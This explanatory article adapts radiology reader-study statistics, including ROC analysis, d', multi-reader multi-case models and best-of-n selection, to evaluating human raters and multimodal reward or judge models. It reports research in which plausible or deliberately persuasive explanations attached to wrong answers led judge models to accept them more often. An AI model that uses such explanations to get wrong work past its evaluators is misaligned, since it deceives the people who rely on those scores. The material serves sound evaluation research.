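# Radiology reader-study methods for evaluating multimodal reward models and human raters

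## Reader studies and the judging of answers about images

In a reader study, several people judge the same medical images, and an investigator scores their judgments against a diagnosis established by other means, such as a biopsy. Radiologists run these studies to learn whether a new scanner, display or computer aid helps doctors find disease. They need several readers because two competent radiologists can disagree about the same scan, which makes one doctor's results with a new machine weak evidence of how another doctor will do.

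Developers of vision-language models have a similar problem, because they need to judge the answers these models write to questions about images. Human raters do some of the judging, and multimodal reward models do some by scoring or ranking responses to prompts that contain images. Developers use the scores to train or evaluate the models that wrote the responses. Both human raters and reward models make mistakes. Radiology researchers have had statistical methods for studying fallible judges of images since at least the 1990s, and much of that work also applies to judging model answers.

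Both fields can use the same terms. A *reader* is the radiologist, human rater or model that makes the judgment. A *case* is the thing judged, a *treatment* is the condition under comparison, and a *reading* is one reader's judgment of one case under one treatment.

### A reader study from start to finish

In *AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images*, Twilt, Saha and colleagues (2025) compared doctors' readings of scans with and without an AI aid to see whether the aid helps them find clinically significant prostate cancer.

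The investigators began with 360 men whose outcomes they already knew. Tissue samples had shown clinically significant cancer in 122 of them. For the other 238, the investigators required at least three years of follow-up to confirm the absence of such cancer. Labels that investigators treat as true when scoring readers form the *reference standard*.

Sixty-one readers from 53 centers in 17 countries then took part. Reading all 360 scans twice would have been a heavy burden, so the investigators divided readers and scans into six groups, and each reader received 60 scans. The readers saw the images along with facts such as the man's age and blood test result, but not the biopsy result. For each scan, they marked suspicious spots and rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they suspected cancer. In the first session, each reader had the aid for half the scans. Four weeks later, each read the same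 60 scans in a new order with the conditions swapped. The gap, which radiologists call a washout, gives readers time to forget individual scans, and the swap keeps practice or fatigue from favoring one condition.

The 0–100 scores matter because a yes-or-no answer mixes up how well a doctor tells sick patients from healthy ones with how readily that doctor calls a patient sick. Twilt and colleagues used the scores to compute each reader's AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen man with cancer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen man without it. The average AUC was 0.882 without the aid and 0.916 with it, and they estimated the gain at 0.033 (95% confidence interval 0.018 to 0.049).

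That interval accounts for chance in which 360 men and which 61 doctors were included, since a different group of either would have given a somewhat different average. An analysis that accounts for both is called a *multi-reader multi-case* analysis. Its purpose, according to Gallas's talk for the US Food and Drug Administration, *Tutorial on Reader Study Designs and MRMC Analysis* (2022), is to get results that generalize to the populations of readers and cases.

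Smaller studies follow the same plan. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) had six radiologists each read all 258 cases, a fully crossed design, without seeing clinical or pathologic data. Average AUC rose from 0.921 to 0.953 with AI assistance. But every radiologist read the cases without assistance first, so practice may account for some of the gain. Several of the investigators also work for the company that makes the software.

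Sample size can also limit the effects a study detects. *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation* reports no significant benefit from a commercial aid, with an AUC of 0.87 against 0.86, from six readers and 100 patients. Kwon and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 239 cases for an 85% chance of detecting a gain of 0.03. A study of 100 patients could easily miss an effect as small as the one Twilt and colleagues measured, and the two prostate studies tested different software, so their results do not really contradict each other.

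### Reward models, judge models and preference pairs

*VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for models that judge responses to questions about images, includes a photograph of a public restroom with the question "How many sinks and mirrors are there in the public restroom?" One response correctly gives three sinks and three mirrors. Another gives two sinks and four mirrors, and adds that the taps have sensors and that matching hand dryers hang above. Two responses to the same prompt, one of them labelled as better, form a *preference pair*.

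A model can judge the pair in either of two ways, which Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Judge Once*, describe. A discriminative reward model reads the photo, the question and a response, and outputs a single number *r*. Developers usually train it on preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns a difference in scores into a probability that the chosen response beats the rejected one:

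P(chosen beats rejected) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_chosen − r_rejected))

Training adjusts the model to raise this probability over many labelled pairs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an untrained model scores the correct restroom answer 1.2 and the wrong one 2.0. By the formula, the correct answer has a 31% chance of winning, and the next training step raises its score relative to the wrong answer's.

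A *judge model* is a general language or vision-language model instructed to grade or compare responses. It writes out a verdict, sometimes after reasoning, and needs no special scoring component. Developers can also use it as a reward model.

In one test, Li and colleagues had a small vision-language model write eight answers to each question on a hard multimodal exam, then had a judge model choose among them. When GPT-4o chose, the small model's accuracy rose from 35.7% to 52.5%. If a judge used this way preferred the wrong count of sinks, the user would get the wrong count.

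Preference pairs often come from human raters, who see the image, the prompt and several responses, and either pick the best response or rank them all. For one of their benchmarks, Yang and colleagues had annotators rank eight responses to each of 240 prompts, so each ranking yields 28 pairs. For another benchmark, about videos, they collected about 94,000 pairwise judgments from crowd workers. Some of these judgments formed cycles, in which raters preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. An algorithm produced a consistent ranking by deleting some of the links that the judgments had created. This reduced the number of links from 57,998 to 45,036, a loss of more than a fifth.

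Other pairs are labeled without using a rater's preference. One of the datasets behind VL-RewardBench makes its rejected responses by inserting errors into correct image descriptions, so the response with the added errors is known to be the worse one.

### How a benchmark scores a judge

A judge's score on a benchmark is its *pairwise accuracy*, the share of preference pairs for which it picks the response labelled better, without seeing the labels. Random guessing scores 50% on average. VL-RewardBench has 1,250 pairs, and Multimodal RewardBench, from Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025), has 5,211. On VL-RewardBench, Li and colleagues asked each model about each pair five times, shuffling the order of the two responses, and took the majority verdict. GPT-4o scored 65.8%, or 62.4% when the three task categories count equally. With the categories weighted equally, Yang and colleagues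 later reported 75.0% for GPT-5 and 82.2% for their own reward model, which has only four billion parameters.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama-3.2-90B and Qwen2-VL-7B all judged the restroom pair incorrectly. Each chose the response that described two sinks and four mirrors, and called it accurate. Claude also credited the response for its additional details. One case is not enough to tell whether the models miscounted or favored the response because it was longer and more assured.

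The scores are hard to interpret without knowing how the pairs were selected. For the general and hallucination categories, Li and colleagues had four small models judge a large pool of pairs and kept only the 3,785 that all four got wrong. Human checkers then removed pairs that were mislabeled or ambiguous, leaving 932. Qwen2-VL-7B was one of the four filtering models, so its overall score of 28.3%, far below chance, largely reflects this selection. When the same researchers drew pairs at random from the same kinds of task, Gemini models scored above 95%.

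The remaining 318 pairs test reasoning and did not go through that filter. This weakens one of the paper's main conclusions, that judge models fail at basic perception more than at reasoning. Error rates were above 67% for questions about what is in the image and 41.8% for reasoning, but the researchers had picked the perception pairs because small models failed them. These error rates are therefore not enough to show that judge models are worse at perception, although they may be.

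### Matching the two practices

A reader study can be applied to the judging of AI responses in two ways, depending on what the investigator wants to compare. In a *system comparison*, two vision-language models answer the same questions and a panel of judges rates the answers. In a *judge comparison*, the study evaluates the judges themselves.

| | Radiology reader study | System comparison | Judge comparison |
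|---|---|---|---|
| Case | A patient | The restroom photo and question, with the response each system writes | The restroom photo and question, with a labelled pair of responses |
| Treatment | Reading with or without an aid | The system that wrote the response | None: the readers are what is compared |
| Reader | A radiologist | A human rater or judge model | The reward model, alongside human raters or other models |
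| Reading | A suspicion score from 0 to 100 | A score for one response | A choice between two responses |
| Reference standard | Biopsy or follow-up | Optional: the ratings can be the outcome | The label on the pair |
| Result | Difference in average AUC | Difference in average rating | Difference in pairwise accuracy |

A system comparison has nearly the same structure as the prostate study. The photo and question stay the same while the response changes, just as the patient stayed the same while the treatment changed. Each reader judges both systems, so a rater's overall harshness cancels out of the difference. The result can still depend on which questions were sampled and on whether some raters favor one system more than other raters do. Investigators usually want the result to hold for raters outside the panel, so they treat readers as a *random* factor, a sample from a wider population,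 which requires several readers. Goh, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, quote advice to use at least four. When a single judge model does all the rating, the study cannot estimate how much readers vary, and its conclusion applies only to that judge.

A comparison between a reward model and a panel of human raters does not fit this structure. The reward model is a *fixed* factor, meaning that the investigator wants to know about this particular model, not a population of reward models. Its measured accuracy varies with the choice of cases and any randomness in its output, while the human panel's average also varies with the choice of people. No rater appears on both sides of the comparison, so a rater's harshness does not cancel out as it does when the same raters are used for both.

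The prostate study contains both comparisons. The gain of 0.033 compares each doctor's aided readings with the same doctor's unaided ones. The AI system alone reached an AUC of 0.947, which is 0.065 above the unaided doctors. This larger difference is between one fixed reader and a sample of 61 doctors, so it needs its own error calculation.

Comparing two reward models on a benchmark with no human panel is simpler, because only the cases vary. An accuracy of 65.8% on 1,250 pairs has an ordinary standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. This figure assumes that the pairs are a random sample of the pairs of interest, which is plainly not true of VL-RewardBench.

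### Where the analogy is strong and where it is weak

The restroom question is a good match for radiology because the evidence is in the image and anyone who looks carefully can count the sinks, yet capable readers still get it wrong. Establishing the correct answer takes work in both fields, but far more in radiology. The prostate scans required a biopsy or three years of waiting, while each pair in VL-RewardBench took a graduate student about 65 seconds. Even at that rate, one pass through the 3,785 filtered pairs takes about 68 hours.

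Many other comparisons between responses can't be settled by a fact such as the number of sinks in an image. If two answers are both correct and one is chattier, raters may differ because they like different things, and there is no equivalent of a biopsy to show who is right. Li and colleagues therefore discarded pairs that differed only in style. That gives their benchmark a usable reference standard, but it leaves out a kind of case that human raters and reward models constantly handle in practice. A reader study of such cases can still measure how much readers disagree, but not how often they are right.

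The other weak point is the independence of readers. Sixty-one radiologists trained in different hospitals make partly different errors, so averaging their judgments helps. Five verdicts from one model come from the same weights and share most of their errors. If a model picks the right response to a difficult pair 40% of the time, a majority of five votes will be right only 32% of the time, because voting amplifies the model's existing tendency. Li and colleagues saw results of this kind. Going from one vote to seven raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 60.3% to 62.7%, while going from one to five lowered Qwen2-VL-72B's by 1.7 points and Molmo-72B's by 2.6.

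Different models may not be independent either. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compares how three human examiners and 26 language models marked essays from the Thai bar exam. On the contested essays, the examiners split two to one, and 22 of the models agreed with the majority. Three examiners are too few to show how a larger human panel would have divided, so this does not prove that the models share a bias. But counting the models as 26 separate opinions would suggest near-consensus on essays that divided the examiners.

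Researchers have already applied several of radiology's tools, or similar ones, to AI judges and the people who label data for them. Li and colleagues measured agreement among their human annotators with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, and found an average of 0.70. Others have applied signal detection theory, the source of ROC analysis, to judge models. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) uses a panel of language models to score the same essays repeatedly and separates the variation due to judges, essays and repetition. That design comes closest to a multi-reader multi-case study, but its cases are texts. Searches of arXiv in late 2026 found no full multi-reader multi-case analysis of a multimodal reward model. Although the method has long been used with radiologists, its use on reward models that judge answers about images is, for now, a proposal.

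## ROC analysis of raters and judge models

A judge that approves most wrong answers may be unable to tell them from right ones, or it may be too lenient. In the first case it needs retraining or replacing, but in the second a stricter threshold may be enough. Signal detection theory distinguishes between these two faults. Engineers and psychologists developed it in the 1950s and 1960s to study how observers detect faint signals in noise.

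### Hits, false alarms and thresholds

A radiologist's *hit rate* (H) is the share of diseased patients the radiologist calls diseased. The *false-alarm rate* (FA) is the share of healthy patients the radiologist calls diseased. For a judge of answers, a hit is accepting a right answer and a false alarm is accepting a wrong one.

The theory assumes that each case gives the reader some amount of evidence, and that the reader answers yes when the evidence passes a threshold. Right answers tend to produce more evidence than wrong ones, but the two distributions overlap. If both are normal curves with the same spread, the two rates are enough to work out how far apart the curves lie and where the threshold sits:

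d' = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. *Discriminability*, d', is the distance between the centers of the two curves, and a reader who guesses has a d' of 0. The *criterion*, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. A reader who accepts readily has a negative c.

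A reader who gives graded ratings supplies several thresholds at once. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give one reader's ratings of CT images from 109 patients with neurological problems, 51 of them abnormal. The reader used five categories, from definitely normal to definitely abnormal. An investigator can count only the top category as a yes, then the top two, and so on:

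| Ratings counted as "abnormal" | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely abnormal | 64.7% | 3.4% | 81.7% |
| Probably abnormal or above | 86.3% | 22.4% | 81.7% |
| Questionable or above | 90.2% | 32.8% | 78.0% |
| Probably normal or above | 94.1% | 43.1% | 74.3% |

The ROC curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate, with the points joined to the corners at 0% and 100%. The area under the curve (AUC) is 0.893 for this reader. The curve uses one score per case, so it does not reflect how many separate abnormalities the reader noticed.

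Accuracy is the same in the top two rows, although the reader misses 18 abnormal patients at the stricter threshold and 7 at the looser one. When two readers have different thresholds, accuracy can rank them in the wrong order. In an invented example, reader A has a d' of 1.5 and a very lenient criterion of −1.2, while reader B has a d' of 1.0 and a neutral criterion of 0. On an equal mix of right and wrong answers, A scores 65% and B scores 69%. With a neutral criterion, A would score 77%.

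Language models, treated as readers, can be about equally accurate but err in opposite directions. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined models deciding whether a request calls for a software tool. Two small models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64, but one rarely called the tool even when it should have, while the other called it most of the time, often unnecessarily.

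### How explanations change a judge's verdict

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest use of signal detection to study judges of answers about images. It tests whether a judge's verdict on an answer changes when the answer comes with an explanation. Its benchmark, JUPE, has a main set of 180 questions about medical images, charts, and pictures that tend to make models describe things that aren't there. GPT-5.4 mini wrote one answer to each question, of which 84 were right and 96 wrong.

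Fourteen vision-language models judged the answers without seeing the reference answers. Each chose among four labels, from definitely incorrect to definitely correct, and the researchers counted the two "correct" labels as acceptance. The judges then saw the same answers with different explanations, which serve as the treatments in a fully crossed design.

Three kinds of explanation supported the answer. The first was the chain of thought that GPT-5.4 mini produced while answering, and the second was a plain justification written afterwards. For example, when a question asked which country on a chart ends with the second-lowest GDP per capita, the plain justification for "Ethiopia" described Pakistan's line as the lowest and Ethiopia's as just above it. The third was the reasoning rewritten with one of 41 persuasion techniques, such as expert endorsement or threats.

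There were also two controls. The vacuous control was generic filler about salient features and spatial arrangement, and the mismatched control was a chain of thought borrowed from another question in the same domain. The averages over the 14 judges were:

| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Change in c | Change in d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% | – | – |
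| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% | −0.39 | +0.04 |
| Chain of thought | 28.6% | 11.7% | −0.45 | +0.09 |
| Persuasion | 29.9% | 12.6% | −0.39 | +0.06 |
| Vacuous | 45.5% | 25.1% | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| Mismatched | 74.5% | 54.0% | +0.95 | +0.05 |

With a supporting explanation, the share of wrong answers that judges rejected fell by 12.5 to 13.8 percentage points. Accuracy fell by less than two points, from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%, because judges also accepted more of the right answers. With the plain justification, rejections fell by 12.7 points among wrong answers, which made up 53% of the cases, and acceptances rose by 10.7 points among right answers, which made up the other 47%, so the two changes nearly canceled out. The effect on accuracy depends on this mix. If 80% of the answers had been wrong, the same changes in behavior would have lowered accuracy by about 8 points, and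 if 20% had been wrong, they would have raised it by about 6.

The criterion moved toward acceptance in 12 of the 14 judges. Mean d' showed no clear change, but the 95% intervals for the three supporting explanations range from −0.16 to +0.31, so a modest gain or loss in discriminability could have gone undetected. The intervals come from resampling the questions, so they apply to these 14 judges and don't account for how results would vary with a different set of judges.

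Filler text, used as a control, made judges slightly stricter, so extra words alone do not cause the leniency. The explanation apparently has to support the particular answer to make judges more lenient. The mismatched control is harder to interpret, because a judge has some reason to distrust an answer whose reasoning is about a different image.

On average, deliberately persuasive explanations reduced rejections no more than a plain justification did. Across the 41 techniques, the amount of persuasive rhetoric, as rated by three language models, did not correlate with the drop in rejections. Judges accepted 36% to 39% of even the wrong answers they had labelled "definitely incorrect" when a supporting explanation was added, compared with 10% when the filler was added.

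Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, instead rejected more wrong answers when explanations were present. Gemini 3.1 Pro became slightly stricter by almost the same amount with real explanations as with filler, so the content seems to have made little difference. Luna's criterion hardly changed, but its d' rose by 0.22 to 0.50 with supporting explanations and by 0.29 with filler. However, explanations made Luna more accepting too on a separate set of questions about locating objects in photographs, so it may not be immune.

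Poor visual perception does not explain the effect, which also appeared on a set of 70 easy questions that Cai and colleagues paired with deliberately wrong answers. The judges could answer 93.2% of these questions correctly themselves, and they rejected about 84% of the wrong answers when these came without explanations. Persuasive explanations lowered that rate to 77%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered every question correctly, yet its rejection rate still fell by 6.2 points.

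### One judge worked by hand

For example, without explanations Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, rejected 40.6% of the wrong answers and 20.7% of the right ones. It therefore accepted 59.4% of the wrong answers, which is its false-alarm rate, and 79.3% of the right ones, which is its hit rate.

z(H) = z(0.793) = 0.82, and z(FA) = z(0.594) = 0.24

d' = 0.82 − 0.24 = 0.58

c = −½ (0.82 + 0.24) = −0.53

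With a chain of thought attached, it rejected 12.5% of the wrong answers and 2.4% of the right ones.

z(H) = z(0.976) = 1.98, and z(FA) = z(0.875) = 1.15

d' = 1.98 − 1.15 = 0.83

c = −½ (1.98 + 1.15) = −1.56

The judge was lenient to begin with and became far more so, and its accuracy fell from about 59% to 52%. An investigator with only the accuracy figures would conclude that explanations made the judge worse at telling right from wrong, but its measured discriminability (d') rose.

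The rise in d' depends on very few cases, though. The judge rejected 2.4% of the 84 right answers, which is two answers. If it had rejected four, d' would have been 0.52, lower than without explanations. The function z is steep near 0% and 100%, so one or two cases can change d' a lot when a judge accepts nearly everything. The change in criterion is much too large for a couple of cases to reverse.

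### When pairwise accuracy equals AUC

Benchmarks for reward models mostly report pairwise accuracy, while radiologists mostly report the area under the ROC curve (AUC). Under certain conditions these are the same number. Green and Swets, who wrote the standard early text on signal detection, showed that AUC equals the share of pairs an unbiased observer gets right in a forced-choice task, where the observer is shown one signal and one piece of noise and asked which is which.

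If a randomly chosen wrong answer has score *t*, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores above it is the hit rate at threshold *t*. Averaging this hit rate over all the wrong answers gives the area under the curve, because the curve's horizontal axis is the share of wrong answers above the threshold. This argument doesn't require the scores to be normally distributed.

The CT reader rated each image separately, but Hanley and McNeil could pair each of the 51 abnormal images with each of the 58 normal ones and check which had the higher rating. Of the 2,958 pairs, the reader rated the abnormal image higher in 2,642, counting each tie as half. This is 89.3%, the same as the area under the ROC curve.

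The theorem assumes that the right and wrong items are drawn independently, but the two responses in a preference pair are not, because they answer the same prompt. A reward model might score the right and wrong responses 0.9 and 0.8 on one prompt, and 0.3 and 0.2 on another. It ranks both pairs correctly, so its pairwise accuracy is 100%. Pooling the responses gives four comparisons between a right response and a wrong one, and the model ranks one of them incorrectly (0.3 against 0.8), so its pooled AUC is 75%.

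This reward model may be working correctly. Bradley–Terry training depends only on score differences between responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores doesn't change the training loss. There is therefore no reason to expect a model trained this way to give scores that are comparable across prompts.

Pooled AUC can also be higher than within-prompt AUC. Suppose an easy prompt has nine right responses and one wrong one, a hard prompt has one right and nine wrong, and a judge scores every response to the easy prompt 0.9 and every response to the hard prompt 0.1. Its pooled AUC is 90%, but its AUC within each prompt is only 50% because it gives right and wrong responses to the same prompt the same score.

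Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found a milder version of this with real scores. GPT-5 rated four text responses to each of 5,000 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall, but only 0.27 within prompts. About three quarters of the variance in its scores was between prompts, which does not help in choosing among responses to the same prompt. Picking the response GPT-5 scored highest captured 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect judge would have achieved.

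The theorem also assumes that a reader gives an item the same score whatever it is compared with. A discriminative reward model meets this assumption because it scores each response separately, but a judge model that reads both responses at once may not. In Landesberg's test, GPT-5 captured 61% of the possible improvement when it compared two responses directly, and 21% when it scored the responses in the same pairs separately. Most of the difference came from ties. A judge's accuracy in one format therefore may not carry over to the other.

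### Ranking, filtering and best-of-n selection

The right measure depends on how the developer will use the judge. If the judge will only rank responses to the same prompt, as when it labels preference pairs for training, pairwise accuracy within prompts is the natural choice. Differences between prompts would lower a pooled AUC without affecting the ranking.

Filtering is another matter. A developer who discards every response below a fixed score applies one threshold to all prompts, so the scores have to be comparable across them. The relevant figures are the pooled hit and false-alarm rates at that threshold. If a share π of the responses is right, then the share of accepted responses that are right is:

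H·π / [H·π + FA·(1 − π)]

For Qwen3-VL-8B on the JUPE questions, π, the share of right answers before filtering, is 84 out of 180, or 47%. Filtering with this judge would raise that share to 54% when the answers have no explanations, but only to 49% when each answer comes with a chain of thought. The higher d' with chains of thought helps the developer only if the threshold also changes.

JUPE's results apply mainly to uses like this, where the judge accepts or rejects single answers. If a judge compares two responses with equally plausible explanations, a shift that raises both scores by the same amount doesn't change its choice. An explanation could still change the choice if only the wrong response had one.

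In best-of-n selection, the developer keeps the highest-scoring of n responses to a prompt. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, proved that the accuracy of this method for a given prompt depends on only two things, the generator's own accuracy π and the verifier's ROC curve for responses to that prompt. (A verifier is a judge that scores answers for correctness.) With two responses, the formula is simple:

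accuracy = π² + 2π(1 − π) × AUC

Suppose a verifier chooses between two independent responses, each right with probability π. Both are right with probability π², and then the choice doesn't matter. Only one is right with probability 2π(1 − π), and the verifier then picks it with probability equal to its AUC. If π is 0.4 and the AUC is 0.8, accuracy rises from 40% to 54%.

As n grows, the winner comes from the very top of the score range, so accuracy depends less on the AUC and more on the ROC curve near the origin, where the threshold is strictest. If the curve leaves the origin with slope *m*, accuracy approaches *m*π / (*m*π + 1 − π). Two verifiers with an AUC of 0.8 could have slopes of 3 and 10 there. With π at 0.4, they would be equally accurate at n = 2, but the first would level off at 67% and the second at 87%.

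Dorner and colleagues tested the theory with Qwen and Llama models on math problems. For a small set of questions, they scored 1,000 responses per question and used the measured curves to predict selection accuracy closely. On one question, several verifiers performed almost identically up to n = 3 and then diverged. Across a whole dataset of grade-school problems, a 4-billion-parameter verifier and a 32-billion-parameter verifier performed equally well with few responses but diverged as the number of responses grew. So a trial with two or three responses is poor evidence of how well a verifier will perform with fifty.

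The paper also compares best-of-n with rejection sampling, in which the generator keeps writing answers until one passes a threshold. For the same average number of samples, rejection sampling does at least as well as best-of-n whenever the ROC curve is concave. Any advantage disappears as the number of samples grows.

Some systems combine the approaches by drawing N candidates and submitting one at random from those the verifier accepts. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) shows that the verifier's false alarms lower this method's success rate by at most N times the false-alarm rate. If a verifier wrongly accepts 1% of bad answers, this lowers the success rate by at most 5 percentage points with five candidates, but with a hundred candidates the bound is 100 points, which is too loose to be useful.

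These results come from text and mathematics, where right and wrong are clear. The proofs would also apply to answers about images, but the curves may have different shapes. A developer could estimate the curves by sampling many responses to each of a few dozen image questions and having people check the responses against the images. *VL-RewardBench* has only one pair of responses per prompt, which is too little data to draw a curve for any single prompt.

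### Comparing judges by their whole curves

Comparing judges at their default thresholds may be misleading if each judge can operate at many thresholds. Chen, Chen and colleagues made this argument in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (August 2026). They scored a judge on how often it correctly kept its verdict after edits that changed only the wording of a scientific claim, and how often it correctly changed its verdict after edits that made the claim go further than the evidence.

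A judge with an adjustable threshold can trade its score for catching meaningful changes against its score for staying steady on harmless edits. Chen and colleagues call the resulting curve the frontier. They use two hypothetical judges to prove that a comparison at default thresholds can pick the worse judge. The first judge's two scores always add up to 1 and the second's always add up to 1.05, so the second is better everywhere along the frontier. If the first catches 90% of the meaningful changes at its default threshold and the second catches 10%, anyone who compares only those figures will choose the first. Chen and colleagues therefore compare judges along the whole frontier, or by how many meaningful changes they catch when they are equally steady on the harmless edits.

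The axes differ from those of an ROC curve, but the reasoning is the same. Judges of answers about images could likewise be compared by their hit rates at the same false-alarm rate. When two judges' curves cross, neither judge is better overall, and the choice should depend on which part of the curve the developer will use. Best-of-n with many candidates uses the part near the origin, where false-alarm rates are low.

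The argument depends on someone adjusting the threshold. Many people who use a judge model just copy a prompt and accept the verdicts, so their results depend on the default threshold. A study meant to guide these users should report performance at that threshold as well as the ROC curve.

Moving a judge model's threshold is also less straightforward than moving the threshold on a radiologist's ratings. The simplest method is to add an instruction. When Cai and colleagues told judges to be conservative, rejection of wrong answers rose by 22.7 points for Gemma 3-12B but fell by 1 point for InternVL3.5-8B. Dong and colleagues instead altered models' internal activations, which moved one Mistral model's criterion from +0.39 to −0.13 on the tool-use task. Overall, such changes did not significantly affect discriminability in their tests.

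Changing a model's sampling temperature, which controls how random its output is, can change its AUC as well as its criterion. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) ran 168,000 trials in which three language models answered factual questions at seven temperatures, using the probability each model gave to its own answer as the evidence. Raising the temperature moved the criterion, but it also raised the AUC by 0.07 to 0.15, partly because the models gave different answers, and accuracy fell. A developer who wants to change only a judge's threshold is better off asking for a score and choosing the cutoff afterwards.

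### Single verdicts, coarse scores and unequal spreads

Some judges return only a verdict, and commercial models may not expose their output probabilities, so these judges seem to provide only a single point instead of an ROC curve. Chen and colleagues get around this by asking every judge for a graded score and applying the same cutoffs to all of them. However, the request for a score then becomes part of the judge being tested. In JUPE at least, such changes did not alter the main result, that explanations raised the scores of wrong answers. It held with scales of 0–1, 0–3 and 0–10, and with judges that reasoned before answering.

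A judge model asked for a graded score may still give nearly binary verdicts. Without explanations, Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled 61.5% of JUPE's wrong answers definitely incorrect and 37.5% definitely correct, and almost never used the two labels in between. Its ROC curve would therefore have little more than one useful point. GPT-5.4 mini spread its verdicts much more, with 53.1% labelled "probably correct". Joining a few ROC points with straight lines usually underestimates the area under a smooth curve, so comparing the two judges' AUCs could put Gemini at a disadvantage because of how it uses the scale.

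A coarse scale can lower the AUC only slightly. Hanley and McNeil got an AUC of 0.893 by joining the points from five rating categories and 0.911 by fitting a smooth curve to the same ratings. Coarse scores are a more serious problem when they are used to select a response, because a tie forces a random choice. Landesberg let GPT-5 give any score from 0 to 100, but GPT-5 used only about 20 values, and two thirds of the comparisons between responses to the same prompt were ties. When GPT-5 compared tied responses directly, it agreed with the reference 78.5% of the time, so it could often tell them apart. Averaging repeated scores may also help. Dorner and colleagues averaged five scores for each answer to get a finer scale.

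The assumption of equal spreads is a bigger problem for d'. Plotting z(H) against z(FA) at several thresholds tests it. Normal distributions give a straight line, with a slope of 1 if the spreads are equal. Cacioli found slopes below 1 in all 42 combinations of model, dataset and temperature, the lowest being 0.52. The models were assessing their own answers to text questions, so the figures may not hold for judges of images, but they are a reason to check for equal spreads rather than assume them.

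With unequal spreads, d' changes when only the threshold has moved. Take a slope of 0.6 and a judge with z(H) = 1 and z(FA) = 0, which gives a d' of 1. If the judge relaxes its threshold until z(FA) = 1, then z(H) rises to 1.6 and d' drops to 0.6, although the judge separates right from wrong as well as before. An alternative measure, d_a, allows for the slope *s*:

d_a = √[2 / (1 + s²)] × [z(H) − s·z(FA)]

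It comes to 1.21 at both thresholds. Levi, Danino and colleagues (2026), in *Reject common measures like d′ and Corrected Recognition, embrace da*, tested such measures on simulated memory experiments. They compared conditions with the same discriminability but different thresholds, so a sound measure should show a difference only 5% of the time. Percent correct, d' and the area under straight lines joining the points all showed one too often, while d_a did well in nearly all the simulations.

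This matters for JUPE because its d' values come from one threshold per judge. If the judges' slopes are below 1, a move toward acceptance would lower d' even with no change in discriminability, so the flat average could hide a real improvement. If the slopes are above 1, the same move would raise d' and could hide a decline. The two points for Qwen3-VL-8B lie on a line with a slope of about 1.27, so they could belong to a single ROC curve, and the lower threshold could account for the entire apparent gain in d' from 0.58 to 0.83. The rejection rates show the shift toward acceptance whatever the slopes are. The four-label verdicts that Cai and colleagues collected give up to three thresholds per judge, enough to estimate the slope at least roughly for judges that use all four labels.

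## The multi-reader multi-case model

Suppose five people rate 200 answers about images under an old rubric, then again under a new one, and their average AUC rises from 0.80 to 0.84. Before recommending the new rubric more widely, we need to know whether the choice of raters and answers could explain the whole gain. The multi-reader multi-case model provides a standard error for the gain that accounts for variation in both raters and answers.

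The study yields ten AUCs, one for each rater under each rubric. They tend to rise and fall together because all five raters judged the same answers. If the sample happens to include many blurry photographs, for example, every rater's AUC will probably be lower. The usual formulas for standard errors don't account for this correlation because they assume independent observations.

Some of this correlation is useful. In the online chapter *DBM method background*, Chakraborty repeats Robert Wagner's analogy of measuring from shore the masts of two adjacent boats in rough water. Each measured height varies wildly, but the difference between them stays fairly constant because the same wave lifts both boats. Similarly, a batch of hard answers can lower a rater's AUC under both rubrics and leave the difference about the same.

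### How the method developed

Before the 1990s, investigators estimated the effect of case selection by splitting their cases into small groups, computing an AUC for each, and measuring how much the AUCs varied. To measure a reader's consistency, they had to have the reader interpret some or all of the cases again. The estimates were poor because they were based on so few numbers. In a follow-up to one of Chakraborty's studies in the 1980s, some of the estimated variances were negative, which is impossible for a true variance.

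Dorfman, Berbaum and Metz published the first practical method in 1992, and Obuchowski and Rockette published another in 1995. The two methods looked quite different and could give different p-values for the same data. From 2005 on, Hillis and colleagues showed that both give the same test statistic if they use the same accuracy measure and estimate the correlations the same way. Hillis also replaced the calculation that had made the p-values differ. The combined method is still in use. *Effect of Image Enhancement Filters on the Detection of Periapical Radiolucent Lesions*, a study of dental X-rays, calls it the standard approach for this kind of study.

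### The Obuchowski–Rockette model

Obuchowski and Rockette's model treats each AUC as a sum of five parts:

AUC_ij = μ + τ_i + R_j + (τR)_ij + ε_ij

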